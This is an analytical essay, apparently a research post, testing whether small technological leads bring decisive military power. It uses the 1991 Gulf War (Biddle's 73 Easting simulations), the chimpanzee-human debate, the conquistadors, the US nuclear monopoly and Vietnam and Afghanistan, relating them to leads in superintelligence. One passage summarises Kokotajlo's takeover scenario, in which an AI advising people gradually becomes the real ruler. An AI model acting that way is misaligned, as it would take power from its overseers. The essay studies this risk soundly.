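In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Aschenbrenner puts the Coalition's lead in military technology at 20 to 30 years. The Coalition had guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, better fighter jets and reconnaissance, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. He writes that the difference "wasn't godlike or unfathomable", yet the ground war took only 100 hours. By his figures, 292 Coalition soldiers and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died, and the Coalition lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000.

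Aschenbrenner then argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. He expects superintelligent AI to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, and to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. By Kokotajlo's reasoning, a lead of two or three years would then be like one of 20 or 30. The argument holds only if AI speeds up military research that much and a lead of 20 to 30 years is enough to win wars easily. The Gulf War is evidence only about the second condition.

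Some of Aschenbrenner's numbers need correcting. He says that the Coalition barely matched the Iraqis in troops, tanks and artillery, although attackers normally need three to five times as many soldiers as entrenched defenders. Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, cites an official survey that put 200,000 to 220,000 Iraqi soldiers in the area when the ground war began, against 795,000 Coalition troops. The Coalition therefore outnumbered the Iraqis overall, though not in several of the most important battles. Biddle also gives lower Coalition losses than Aschenbrenner does, at 240 dead and 15 tanks, which makes the result even more one-sided.

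The Coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the 1967 Six-Day War. According to Biddle, even the most accurate published forecast of Coalition casualties was three times too high, and most forecasts were more than ten times too high.

### The Battle of 73 Easting

The best-documented battle of the war took place during a sandstorm on 26 February 1991, on a mostly featureless stretch of desert near a map line called 73 Easting. The US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment was scouting ahead of a much larger force, looking for the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite troops. Only the Americans had thermal sights, which detect heat. *73 Easting Battle Replication* (Christenson and Zirkle, 1992) reports that crews could generally see 1,500 metres or more with thermal sights, but only 400 to 600 metres by eye.

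At about 4 p.m., a US troop of 9 M1 tanks and 12 Bradley fighting vehicles ran into the main Iraqi position. In about 40 minutes, it hit 37 T-72 tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles. Two neighbouring troops also attacked, and after dark the northernmost of the three beat back an Iraqi counterattack that came in several waves. In all, the Iraqis lost 113 armoured vehicles. Iraqi fire destroyed one Bradley and killed one American.

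US crews hit their targets with 85% of their shots. In the earlier example of two gunners taking turns, a gunner with that accuracy who gets three shots before an equally accurate opponent can fire wins 99.7% of the time.

*73 Easting*, the proceedings of a conference on the battle (Orlansky and Thorpe, 1992), reports that the Iraqis outnumbered the Americans three to one. Christenson and Zirkle's count of armoured fighting vehicles shows a narrower gap, 91 to 65. Researchers walked the battlefield, interviewed participants and went through records, including radio traffic, to re-create the battle vehicle by vehicle on a computer.

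### What the Iraqis got wrong

Biddle first considered whether bombing had beaten the Iraqis before the ground attack. Six weeks of air strikes had destroyed nearly half of their tanks, but about 2,000 remained, and the Republican Guard had lost less than a quarter of its tanks. At least 600 of the surviving tanks belonged to units that fought back. At 73 Easting, Iraqi soldiers kept shooting at US vehicles a few hundred metres away, and some infantry hid until the Americans had passed, then fired rockets at them from behind.

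Better soldiers alone don't explain the result either. The Israelis in 1967 and the Royal Marines in the Falklands in 1982 were far more skilled than their opponents, but their loss rates were at least ten times the Coalition's. Biddle argues that new technology made the Iraqis' mistakes much more damaging than the same mistakes had been in earlier wars.

One Iraqi mistake was that the Republican Guard left its tanks on the surface and piled loose sand around them, whereas Western armies dig their tanks into the ground and hide the soil. In a flat desert, these mounds were visible from thousands of metres away, and they offered almost no protection. US crews saw their tank rounds go through a mound, through the vehicle behind it and off into the distance.

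The Iraqis also failed to warn their main force. They had placed a few observation posts ahead of it, but the Americans apparently destroyed them before any sent a message. A single word by radio would have been enough, as would an agreement to treat a missed check-in as a sign of attack.

The air campaign made this surprise much worse. Iraqi crews had learned that aircraft targeted vehicles, so many of them stayed in shelters instead of in their tanks. When the first American shells landed, some crews mistook them for another air raid and ran for cover. In one troop's sector, the Americans observed no return fire until about 18 minutes after first contact with the main Iraqi line.

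### Refighting the battle

Biddle tested his explanation with Janus, a US Army simulation that models individual weapons. In the simulation, he corrected the two Iraqi mistakes, removed US technology or made the American advance less orderly, then compared the results with a simulation of the battle as it happened. "Air supremacy" here means the Coalition's freedom to bomb Iraqi forces. The bombing had kept Iraqi crews out of their tanks.

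| US side | Iraqi mistakes | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| As in the real battle | Poor positions and no warning | 2 |
| As in the real battle | No warning | 5 |
| As in the real battle | Poor positions | about 2 |
| As in the real battle | Neither | almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions | 39 |
| No thermal sights or air supremacy | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |
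| Badly formed advance | Poor positions and no warning | over 25 |

Correcting only one of the two mistakes hardly helped the Iraqis. If they had warning but stayed behind their sand mounds, the Americans destroyed them from too far away for the Iraqis to see them and shoot back. If they dug in properly but had no warning, the Americans reached many of their tanks before the crews were ready. If both mistakes were corrected, the Americans lost more than 70% of their vehicles, and Iraqi losses fell from 86 to about 30.

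The value of the thermal sights depended on what the Iraqis did. When the Iraqis made both mistakes, removing the sights raised US losses from 2 to 16. When the Iraqis had warning, removing the sights raised US losses from about 2 to 39. Warning made no difference against Americans with thermal sights, but it more than doubled the losses of Americans without them. No single number can therefore describe how much the sights contributed to the victory.

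The last row of the table shows that the Americans could also waste their advantage. Biddle split the regiment into nine small groups, each three kilometres behind the one in front. Each group could still destroy some Iraqi tanks from a distance, but not enough to stop the survivors from shooting back when the group came within view. The same thing happens in Lanchester's model when an army sends its units forward in two halves.

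### Why digging in cancelled the range advantage

A well-prepared tank position is a ramp dug into the ground. At the deep end, the whole tank is below the surface, and only the commander, in the open hatch, can look out. At the shallow end, the turret is above ground, so the tank can fire but the enemy can also hit it.

In the sandstorm, an Iraqi commander at the deep end of a ramped pit could have seen only a few hundred metres, so he would have kept his tank down. An American gunner 1,500 metres away had a sight that could pick out a tank at that distance, but not through earth. The Iraqi tank would have driven up the ramp only once its commander saw the Americans, when they were close enough for both sides to see each other. Biddle puts the sights' potential range advantage at more than 1,600 metres, and digging in would have removed nearly all of it.

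This protection works only for a side that can wait. The Iraqis were blocking a route, so they could stay hidden until the Americans came to them. When they left their positions to counterattack, they had to cross open ground, where the American sights worked as well as ever.

### Equal sights and clear weather

Christenson and Zirkle, who built the model of the battle that Biddle used, found stronger evidence for the role of technology in some of their own experiments. When they gave both sides thermal sights, the Americans lost nearly two vehicles for every Iraqi one, even though many Iraqi vehicles were facing the wrong way, as in the real battle. When the researchers also turned the Iraqi vehicles to face the attack, the Americans lost about 65 of their 67 vehicles. Turning the vehicles without giving them better sights had made little difference. Christenson and Zirkle concluded that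 superior sensors were a major cause of the simulated American victory.

But the sensors were superior partly because of the weather. In a simulation with clear skies, the Iraqis could see almost as far as the Americans, and the two sides lost about the same number of vehicles. Like the 8-point footnotes in the earlier example of two document readers, the sandstorm created conditions in which only one side could see. On a real clear day, American commanders could have called in aircraft and used smoke, so the losses might have been different from those in the simulation.

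The results with equal sights probably don't contradict Biddle's 1997 suspicion that the war would have gone much the same way if the Iraqis had owned American equipment but used it as badly as they used their own. He was thinking of the crews Iraq actually had. Christenson and Zirkle's experiment shows what good crews could have done with equal sights, because Janus gives every crew American levels of skill unless the user specifies otherwise, and they assumed that every Iraqi vehicle had a crew ready to fight.

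### Evidence from outside the simulation

Biddle also looked for real cases in which skill and advanced technology did not go together. The US Marines fought mostly in M60A1 tanks, a 1960s design without thermal sights, modern armour or the latest guns and ammunition. They attacked prepared positions, and some of the Iraqi divisions they met fought back. Yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did, both in total and as a share of their tanks.

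The Marines' success counts against any explanation that relies on the M1 tank or its sights. Technology may still have mattered, because the Marines attacked under the same air supremacy as the Army. They estimated that most of the Iraqi armoured vehicles destroyed on their front were empty when hit. Biddle sees this as a different version of the same process, in which air power drove crews out of their tanks and the lack of warning kept them from returning.

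His other check comes from the Army's National Training Center in the Mojave Desert, where US units with M1A1 tanks had fought hundreds of mock battles against an opposing force that simulated T-72s. The opposing force almost always won. It had roughly the same equipment as the Iraqis but made very few mistakes. The comparison is imperfect because the opposing force presumably knew the ground better. Still, if better sights and armour were enough for an easy victory, the visiting units should have won far more often.

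### The critics

*International Security*, which had published Biddle's analysis, also published three articles criticising it. Biddle's *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997) sets out their arguments and answers them point by point.

Daryl Press argued that the Coalition had more advantages than it needed, because either its technology or its skill would have been enough on its own. At Burqan, Marines with older equipment repelled an Iraqi counterattack without loss, which Press took as evidence that skill alone was enough. At Wadi al-Batin, M1 tanks fought at short range and still won easily. Press credited their armour, which he said Iraqi rounds couldn't penetrate even from close up.

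Biddle replied that Burqan was too easy a test. The Iraqis were attacking there, and skilled defenders have often repelled attacks with few losses. Most of the Coalition's battles were assaults on prepared positions, in which the attacker normally suffers far heavier losses. In the simulation of such an assault, a skilled American force without thermal sights or air supremacy lost 40 vehicles.

His answer on Wadi al-Batin is stronger. At least 76 Iraqi T-72s fired from stationary positions at very close range and scored between 4 and 11 hits. The Americans were within range, but the Iraqis shot inaccurately. The few shots that struck M1s in the side or rear penetrated their armour, and the Iraqis destroyed four of the tanks. More accurate gunners would presumably have destroyed many more, so the battle isn't evidence that technology would have beaten a skilled defence.

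Press later also rejected the air power explanation, arguing in *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War* (2001) that air power was "neither sufficient nor necessary" for the victory. He gave much of the credit to the superior training and equipment of US and British ground troops. He and Biddle therefore agree that the Coalition had large advantages in both training and equipment, but disagree on whether it needed both.

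Thomas Keaney, by contrast, gave most of the credit to the air campaign, and Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts largely agreed. In their view, bombing had left the Iraqis unable to see, move or coordinate. Biddle pointed out that the Iraqis still moved about five divisions into the Americans' path after the ground war began. They had also fought poorly in the 1980s against Iran, which posed no serious threat from the air, so bombing can't have been the original cause of their lack of skill.

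Mahnken and Watts also proposed that the Coalition won because it had better "situation awareness", a more accurate picture of events on the battlefield. Of all the explanations, this is the closest to the claim that whichever side sees more will win. Biddle considered the idea promising but too vague to test. He added that in both battles they offered as illustrations, Khafji and Burqan, the Iraqis surprised the Coalition at the start and still lost. These surprises count against the theory but don't refute it, because the Coalition may have had the better picture for most of each battle.

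### How much can one simulated battle show?

Keaney, Mahnken and Watts objected that Biddle relied too heavily on a single battle. He answered that the simulations took up only about 8 of his article's 40 pages, and that other battles against the Republican Guard had gone the same way. At Medina Ridge, for example, a US brigade destroyed an Iraqi brigade of about the same size in 40 minutes without losing a soldier. This is a good defence of his account of what happened, but it doesn't show what a better Iraqi army would have done, because 73 Easting was the only battle he simulated with the Iraqi mistakes corrected.

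The loss of almost 50 vehicles also depended on more than digging and a radio call. Apart from the two mistakes, Biddle's simulated Iraqis matched Americans in shooting, coordination and vehicle maintenance, so correcting both mistakes made them close to an American-quality army with Iraqi equipment. The real Republican Guard could still have missed most of its shots even from perfectly dug ramps.

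How the Iraqi tanks were dug in also mattered. The US Army ran its own simulations with the tanks in fixed positions that left their turrets exposed, instead of on ramps. The results were much closer to those Biddle got when he corrected only one mistake. The most striking number in his table therefore depends on the tanks being able to hide completely until the Americans were close.

The model's agreement with the real battle is limited evidence that it is accurate. The simulation averaged two US losses, and the real number was one. But a model that gave the Americans too large an advantage could have produced almost the same result, because losses can't fall below zero. There was no real battle against which to check its predictions for a skilled Iraqi defence. Christenson and Zirkle averaged three runs for each result, and found that their simulated tanks fired nearly four times as many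 rounds as the real ones.

Biddle also kept the Americans' movements the same in every simulation. The commander of the troop that led the attack told him that his plan would not have changed, but a regiment losing most of its vehicles would probably have stopped and called for help. The simulations are therefore better evidence that the sights' value depended on Iraqi mistakes than of exactly how many vehicles the Americans would have lost.

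### Winning and winning cheaply

Biddle was trying to explain why the Coalition lost so few people, not why it won. Keaney argued that the larger US force behind the regiment would have overrun the Iraqi brigade in any case. Biddle doubted that defenders good enough to destroy most of a regiment would suddenly become helpless, but he agreed that the victory itself had surprised nobody. A more skilled Iraqi army would probably still have lost Kuwait to a larger, better-equipped force, but inflicted much heavier losses on the Coalition.

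The distinction matters because Aschenbrenner expects the leader in superintelligence to be able to destroy a rival's military power without significant casualties, which is a stronger claim than that the leader would win. The Gulf War shows that this can happen when the weaker side makes mistakes that an enemy with better sensors and weapons can exploit. It gives much less reason to expect the same result against an opponent that avoids those mistakes. Such an opponent might also deter the leader from attacking, if the leader expects heavy losses.

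Aschenbrenner could answer that few armies are that good. In the simulations, one uncorrected mistake doomed the Iraqis, and Biddle argues that better weapons leave less room for error. Attackers on foot with short-range machine guns could do only limited damage to a badly prepared defence, while tanks that can hit targets 3,000 metres away could destroy it. If that trend continues, a large enough lead might make even a competent army's ordinary mistakes fatal. Biddle expects technology to change little between equally skilled armies, but he acknowledges that future weapons could prove him wrong.

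The war is weaker evidence about small upgrades. Aschenbrenner estimates that the Coalition's lead was 20 to 30 years, and in the storm its crews could see roughly three times as far as the Iraqis. Even with that advantage, the Americans in the simulation lost most of their vehicles to a well-prepared defence. If American sights had reached only 10% further than the Iraqis could see, an American tank would have had 40 to 60 metres to use the advantage before the Iraqis saw it.

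## What do other historical gaps show?

The Coalition's lead in 1991 was large, so people who expect small advantages to bring great power often cite older cases, especially the difference between human and chimpanzee brains and the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early sixteenth century. By contrast, the US nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 was an enormous lead that did not bring domination.

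### Chimpanzees and humans

Humans and chimpanzees separated only several million years ago, yet humans now decide whether chimpanzees have forests to live in. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects AI to improve itself very quickly at some point, argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that a fairly modest change in brains produced this difference in power. He estimates that the human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but thinks most of the difference in ability comes from how the brain works, not from its size. Evolution can enlarge an organ quickly when a larger one is an advantage, so if a bigger ape brain had been enough, humans would probably have appeared much sooner.

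Yudkowsky also argues that the returns from better brains weren't running out. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work with 19%, and extra thinking were worth little, evolution would keep the saving and the brain would shrink. During human evolution brains grew instead, so better ways of thinking must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. He admits that this shows the direction of the effect but very little about its size.

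In a 2021 written exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky wrote that chimpanzees have at least 95% of humans' "brain tech" but less than 10% of their impact on the environment. He argued that natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so a fairly small change must have let a mind suited to chimpanzee life handle many unfamiliar subjects at once, from metallurgy to nuclear physics. He thought AI developers might find a similar change.

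The 95% is a figure of speech, since nobody knows how to count brain technology. A fourfold increase in brain size, along with millions of years of other changes, is also hard to call a small upgrade.

### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano's reply, quoted at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, is that evolution wasn't optimizing for technology. A chimpanzee gains little from being slightly better at science or at passing on knowledge, so easy improvements in those abilities could go unused for millions of years. Even when such abilities help a whole group, the individual who has them may barely benefit. Once conditions changed and the abilities became advantageous, the easy improvements could evolve quickly.

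AI developers try to make their systems useful from the start, so they should find the easy improvements as they go. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to rise fairly steadily. He also expects that an AI slightly worse than an extremely intelligent one would have almost as much military capability. If he is right, a rival with a slightly worse AI would seldom be helpless.

Yudkowsky answered that this explains why AI might develop differently from humans but gives no positive reason to expect smooth progress. He argued that a small change with very wide effects was possible, whatever evolution was selecting for.

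*Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls Christiano's argument plausible but far from fully convincing. The argument depends on two claims: that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and that AI developers will keep pursuing every simple, powerful improvement. The post gives the first a 50% chance and the second 30%. If the claims are independent, the chance that both are true is 15%. Developers can miss improvements, as AI researchers did when they dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version in their book *Perceptrons*.

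The post also describes how a small improvement in individuals could have a large effect on a group. If learners copy a skill correctly 90% of the time, a chain of copying breaks after ten attempts on average. At 95%, it breaks after twenty. By the same arithmetic, a slightly more reliable model can finish much longer tasks. So even if its individuals improve steadily, a species could shift quite abruptly from losing its discoveries to building on them.

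### The cultural reply

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes much less of humanity's dominance of the planet to individual intelligence. He argues that people dominate because groups share knowledge and pass it down the generations, while a person alone in the wild often can't find food or build a shelter.

Henrich's best evidence in *The Secret of Our Success* (2016) comes from explorers who had human brains but lacked local knowledge. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), Europeans marooned in unfamiliar places usually starved, even where there was plenty to eat. Henrich gives the example of the Burke and Wills expedition, whose members were trapped at Cooper's Creek in Australia and couldn't fish or hunt. They lived for a time on fish from local people and on nardoo, a fern that is harmful unless properly prepared, but Burke and Wills both died. In a larger example,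 Sir John Franklin and 128 officers and crew died on an Arctic expedition after ice trapped them off King William Island, in a region where Inuit had lived for centuries, according to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation.

Clever individuals can even make things worse. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and people make it safe through a long process of soaking and toasting. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* notes that small amounts of cyanide do serious harm over many years but can't be tasted. Someone who reasoned from the available evidence would skip the later steps and slowly poison their family.

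Tests of apes and children support Henrich too. CIFAR reports that chimpanzees and orangutans do almost as well as human toddlers at spatial reasoning, tool use, understanding causes and estimating quantities. Toddlers' brains still have years of growth ahead, so the tests are weaker evidence about adults. The timing of human history is harder to dismiss. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. For most of that time, people with brains much like ours had little power over the rest of nature.

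Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, concludes that the gap between chimpanzees and humans can't be repeated, because humans went from having no cumulative culture to having it, and an AI can't gain the same advantage over us by crossing a threshold we have already crossed. Yudkowsky had anticipated this objection. He argued that individual ability matters as well, since chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly between their brains would probably still never understand linear algebra. He also argued that humans may be only slightly over the threshold, since people need years to teach a skill, whereas AI systems could copy a complete skill from one to another.

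Yudkowsky is right that culture can't fully replace individual ability. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* cites findings that cumulative culture appears only once individuals reach certain levels of problem-solving. His second point is more speculative. He concedes that going from sharing no knowledge to sharing 1% might bring more than going from 1% to 99%, and nobody has measured either step.

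AI training also differs from human evolution. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* points out that each animal starts learning almost from scratch and loses what it has learned when it dies. Once people could pass on more of their knowledge, progress sped up enormously. AI training doesn't discard nearly everything between one small improvement and the next, so it has less to gain from passing on more knowledge.

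If Yudkowsky is right, most small upgrades to an AI system will do little, but one might give it a broad new ability, and rivals could not judge the danger from the size of the change. If Christiano is right, a small upgrade should usually bring a small advantage. On Henrich's account, how clever a model is matters less than the knowledge it can draw on, and rivals whose models have learned from the same books and websites share most of that knowledge. An upgrade that let thousands of copies of a model keep and share what each had learned could matter more than one that made each copy slightly cleverer.

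### The conquistadors

The Spanish and their opponents had the same kind of brain, so the conquests are a closer comparison for a contest between near equals. In an essay for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo argues that small forces with moderately better technology and strategy have sometimes taken over large parts of the world very quickly. He warns that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

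Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlan, and defeated a second Spanish force sent to arrest him. In 1520 a revolt drove him out of the city with heavy losses. He returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, and captured Tenochtitlan.

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, while the empire was suffering from plague and civil war. He invited the emperor to a meeting, ambushed his retinue and seized him. Pizarro then gave orders through the emperor and later through other puppet rulers.

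Afonso de Albuquerque, the Portuguese commander in the Indian Ocean, had the narrower aim of seizing the ports that controlled the region's trade. He had about a thousand European soldiers in most campaigns. His enemies also had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannon than he did.

Kokotajlo doubts that weapons explain these results. If Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, they probably wouldn't have conquered Mexico, even with their better knowledge of the country. He suggests experience was the missing factor. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports along the African coast. Their opponents had never met such an enemy and often misjudged what it would do.

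The technological lead may have been larger than "moderately better" implies, at least in the Americas. The Aztecs and Incas had no steel, horses, guns or ocean-going ships, and foot soldiers who have never faced cavalry need time to learn how to stop it. Some Incas did learn. Manco Inca, a puppet ruler under Pizarro, escaped and rebelled, and his forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, though they couldn't retake the capital.

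The evidence for Spanish cunning also comes largely from the Spanish. Gardiner observes in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish accounts present the conquest as a just war and make the local population seem childlike. Writers with that purpose had reason to exaggerate how easily Cortés outwitted his opponents.

### Disease, allies and political division

The most common objection to Kokotajlo's argument is that disease was the main reason the conquests succeeded. Readers of his essay cited *Guns, Germs and Steel* by Jared Diamond and *1493* by Charles Mann, which both stress the diseases that Europeans brought to people with no immunity. Kokotajlo then read *1493* and found that, according to the book, smallpox arrived after Cortés had fled Tenochtitlan. Smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, and a huge army still defended the city in 1521. Plague played no part in Afonso's campaigns.

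Kokotajlo's reply works better for the fall of Tenochtitlan than for what followed. The epidemics continued for decades and killed most of the population of Mexico, which made it far harder for anyone to drive the Spanish out. In Peru, disease may have helped the Spanish from the beginning. Many historians believe an epidemic killed the previous emperor and so started the civil war that Pizarro exploited.

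Local allies are a more serious problem for the claim that a small force won. Even by the lowest estimate, about 99% of the army that took Tenochtitlan was not Spanish. The Tlaxcalans, the most important allies, had fought the Aztecs for generations and were using the Spanish for their own ends. The Aztecs ruled mainly by collecting tribute from conquered cities, many of which were glad to change sides. So the Spanish added their advantage to one side of a war between large local powers, and it didn't have to outweigh a whole empire by itself.

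But the Spanish ended up ruling their allies as well. Kokotajlo asks why no local leader managed the reverse, by playing quarrelling groups of Spaniards against each other. This was probably partly because the Spanish could keep bringing in people, horses and weapons by sea, while the local powers had no way to attack Spain. The length of the conquest is another part of the answer. Pizarro seized the emperor in 1532, but by Kokotajlo's own account Spain did not fully control the region until 1572.

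Political organisation also mattered. An empire ruled by one man is vulnerable to anyone who captures him. The Maya of Yucatán had no single ruler to seize, and the Spanish took about twenty years to conquer most of the peninsula. The last independent Maya kingdom, further south, held out until 1697.

Kokotajlo says in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that reading several history books didn't change his overall opinion. A weaker version of his claim does hold, which is that a small group with a moderate advantage can win if its opponents are divided and it can recruit some of them. In his AI version, people advised by a better AI defeat people without one, and the AI gradually becomes the real ruler.

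### The US nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only country with the weapon until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. During those four years, the Soviet Union still tightened its control of eastern Europe, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin.

One reason is that the United States had very few bombs: about 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. It stored them in parts, and a team of 39 people needed more than two days to assemble one. In 1948, only about 30 American bombers could carry them. The B-29s that the United States sent to Britain as a warning during the Berlin blockade could not carry atomic bombs.

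By 1949 the stockpile had grown to about 170 bombs, but even that might not have won a war. That May, a US military committee led by Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. It didn't expect this alone to make the Soviet Union surrender, or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe. The Soviet Union had lost roughly ten times as many people in the Second World War and kept fighting.

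Political restraint was another reason. President Truman kept the bombs in civilian hands and reserved the decision to use them for himself. In 1946 his government proposed placing atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected the proposal. Some people wanted to exploit the monopoly while it lasted, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. But the American public had just been through a world war, and the army had sent most of its soldiers home.

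The American lead was also shorter than the US government expected. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb, gave the Soviet Union details of its design, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. As late as the summer of 1949, the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet test was mid-1953. Believing it had about four more years gave the US government less reason to act at once.

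Kokotajlo uses the same episode to argue that a lead can last despite espionage, because the Soviet Union needed four more years even with spies inside the American project. Both readings are fair, since the spies didn't close the gap immediately but helped to close it before the United States had built a large arsenal of the new weapon.

### Unusable or merely unused?

The United States probably could not have used its nuclear monopoly to dominate the Soviet Union until at least 1948. A few dozen bombs could have destroyed several cities, but could not have disarmed or occupied a country of that size. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have overrun America's allies in Europe.

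However, the small number of bombs was partly a choice. After the war, many scientists left the weapons laboratories, and production was less urgent than in 1945. A government set on domination would have built bombs and bombers much faster. It might have had a usable lead by 1948 or 1949, but using it would have meant a war that few Americans would have supported.

If the monopoly had lasted until 1953, restraint would have mattered much more, because by then the United States had more than 1,000 nuclear weapons and had tested a hydrogen bomb. At the pace the United States chose, four years were too short to go from building the first weapon to having enough of them to dominate. The case therefore doesn't rule out that a monopoly on a powerful weapon could bring domination. Even without domination, the monopoly may have deterred a Soviet attack on western Europe, though nobody can tell whether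 the Soviet Union would otherwise have attacked.

### Vietnam and Afghanistan

The United States also had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan, but failed to achieve its main political aims in either. In Vietnam, US forces won most of the large battles and killed many times as many soldiers as they lost. But they were there to preserve a non-communist South Vietnam, and North Vietnam captured Saigon in April 1975, two years after the last US combat troops left. In Afghanistan, US aircraft and special forces helped Afghan militias drive the Taliban from power in about two months in 2001. The United States then spent twenty years supporting a new government, which collapsed in August 2021 as US troops withdrew. Its technological lead was about as large during those twenty years as it had been in the invasion. The lead helped US forces destroy targets and capture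 territory, but it didn't make Afghans loyal to the government in Kabul. Both opponents could also hide, retreat across a border and wait, and they could accept heavier losses for longer because they had more at stake than the Americans did.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Size of the gap | Local allies | Time | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and chimpanzees | Modest in brain design, vast in accumulated knowledge | None | Hundreds of thousands of years | None | Dominance as a side effect |
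| Cortés in Mexico | Large in weapons, none in brains | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors | 2 years to take the capital | Conquest | Success |
| Pizarro in Peru | Large in weapons, none in brains | Inca factions | 40 years to full control | Conquest | Success |
| Afonso in the Indian Ocean | Moderate, mostly in ships and guns | Rivals of local rulers | Less than 10 years | Ports and trade | Mostly success |
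| US nuclear monopoly | Total, in one weapon | Western Europe, exposed to the Soviet army | 4 years | Containing the Soviet Union | No domination |
| Vietnam | Large | South Vietnam's government and army | 8 years of US ground war | Preserving a government | Failure |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | Very large | Afghan militias | About 2 months | Removing a government | Success |
| Afghanistan, 2002 to 2021 | Very large | A new Afghan government and army | Almost 20 years | Preserving a government | Failure |

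The size of a technological lead is a poor predictor of who wins. Afonso had the smallest lead of any of the commanders and achieved most of what he wanted, while the United States had the largest lead in its war in Afghanistan and lost.

Allies help to explain the successes, but the number of allies does not, since South Vietnam had a very large army and still fell. In Mexico, and in Afghanistan in 2001, the allies already had their own reasons to fight and a common enemy to remove. The South Vietnamese army and the later Afghan army had to hold a country together, and they depended on foreign money and air support that eventually stopped.

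The stronger side's aim probably matters most. A side that only wants to take a port or remove a ruler can finish before its opponent adapts. If the aim is to control a population, the opponent has years to learn, as Manco Inca did, and can win by outlasting the stronger side. The Spanish did achieve lasting control, but they settled permanently while epidemics were killing many of the people who might have resisted.

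Other strong powers can also stop a leader from using its advantage. Kokotajlo claimed in a 2019 essay that any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the others hadn't resisted. An AI developer slightly ahead of several capable rivals is more like one of those powers than like Pizarro.

### Which leads people remember

All of these cases became famous because of how they ended, so they can't show how often a lead is decisive. Suppose 40 small expeditions each have a 5% chance of conquering an empire. The chance that at least one succeeds is 87%, and on average two will. Later generations will read about the two successes and conclude that small expeditions are formidable, although the other 38 failed.

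Kokotajlo considered this objection and rejected it. He argues that three such conquerors from one small region in one short period can't be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors had few failures to set against their successes. He had never heard of Afonso until the day he wrote the essay. He predicted from the stories of Cortés and Pizarro that a similar conqueror must have existed around that time, looked for one, and found Afonso.

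That support is weaker than it seems, because a search for successful conquerors in an age of conquest leaves out those who failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force sent to arrest Cortés, later tried to conquer Florida. Of the about 300 men he took inland in 1528, four reached Mexico eight years later. Hernando de Soto landed in Florida in 1539 with more than 600 men. His expedition conquered nothing, and about half of the men died, including de Soto. Both expeditions had steel, horses and guns, and both faced societies much smaller than the Aztec Empire. Even Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513, which left the Red Sea trade route open to his rivals.

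Spain and Portugal conquered far more from their opponents than their opponents conquered from them, so Europeans had some advantage and their successes weren't pure luck. But these failures show that the same advantage often wasn't enough.

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* raises an even more basic objection to the chimpanzee comparison, which is that it is a sample of one, and looks at other species of unequal intelligence. Chimpanzees are smarter than most of the animals around them but don't rule over those animals. The human case also involves a selection effect, because a species that gained slightly better brains without becoming dominant wouldn't be around to write about the question.

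Leads that changed little are easy to forget, even when they were impressive at the time. Kokotajlo cites nineteenth-century warships as evidence that a new design could make whole fleets obsolete within a decade. In 1859 France launched *Gloire*, the first ocean-going warship with iron armour, which threatened to make Britain's wooden battleships useless. Britain launched *Warrior*, a larger ship with an iron hull, the following year, and France never got to use its lead, which few people other than naval historians have heard of.

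Surprising defeats also attract attention. Vietnam and Afghanistan are famous partly because people expected the stronger side to win, so a list of such wars would make technology look less useful than it is. A fair count would start with all the leads that existed at a given date, regardless of what happened next, and record how many of them decided a contest.

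## Where does the comparison between military leads and AI leads fail?

France's lead in ironclad warships lasted about a year. Leads in AI have usually been shorter, and none has come close to the 20 to 30 years that Aschenbrenner attributes to the Coalition in the 1991 Gulf War. Rivals can also copy a model more easily than a tank, and a model gives its owner no power until people use it. Both facts make a short lead in AI worth less than the Gulf War comparison implies. But a model can also help build its successor, which could make a short lead worth more.

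### Decades against months

Seventeen models held the highest ECI score between February 2024 and June 2026. Epoch AI found that their median time in first place was about seven weeks. GPT-4, which led before them, held first place for 352 days, and no model since has led for as long as 100 days.

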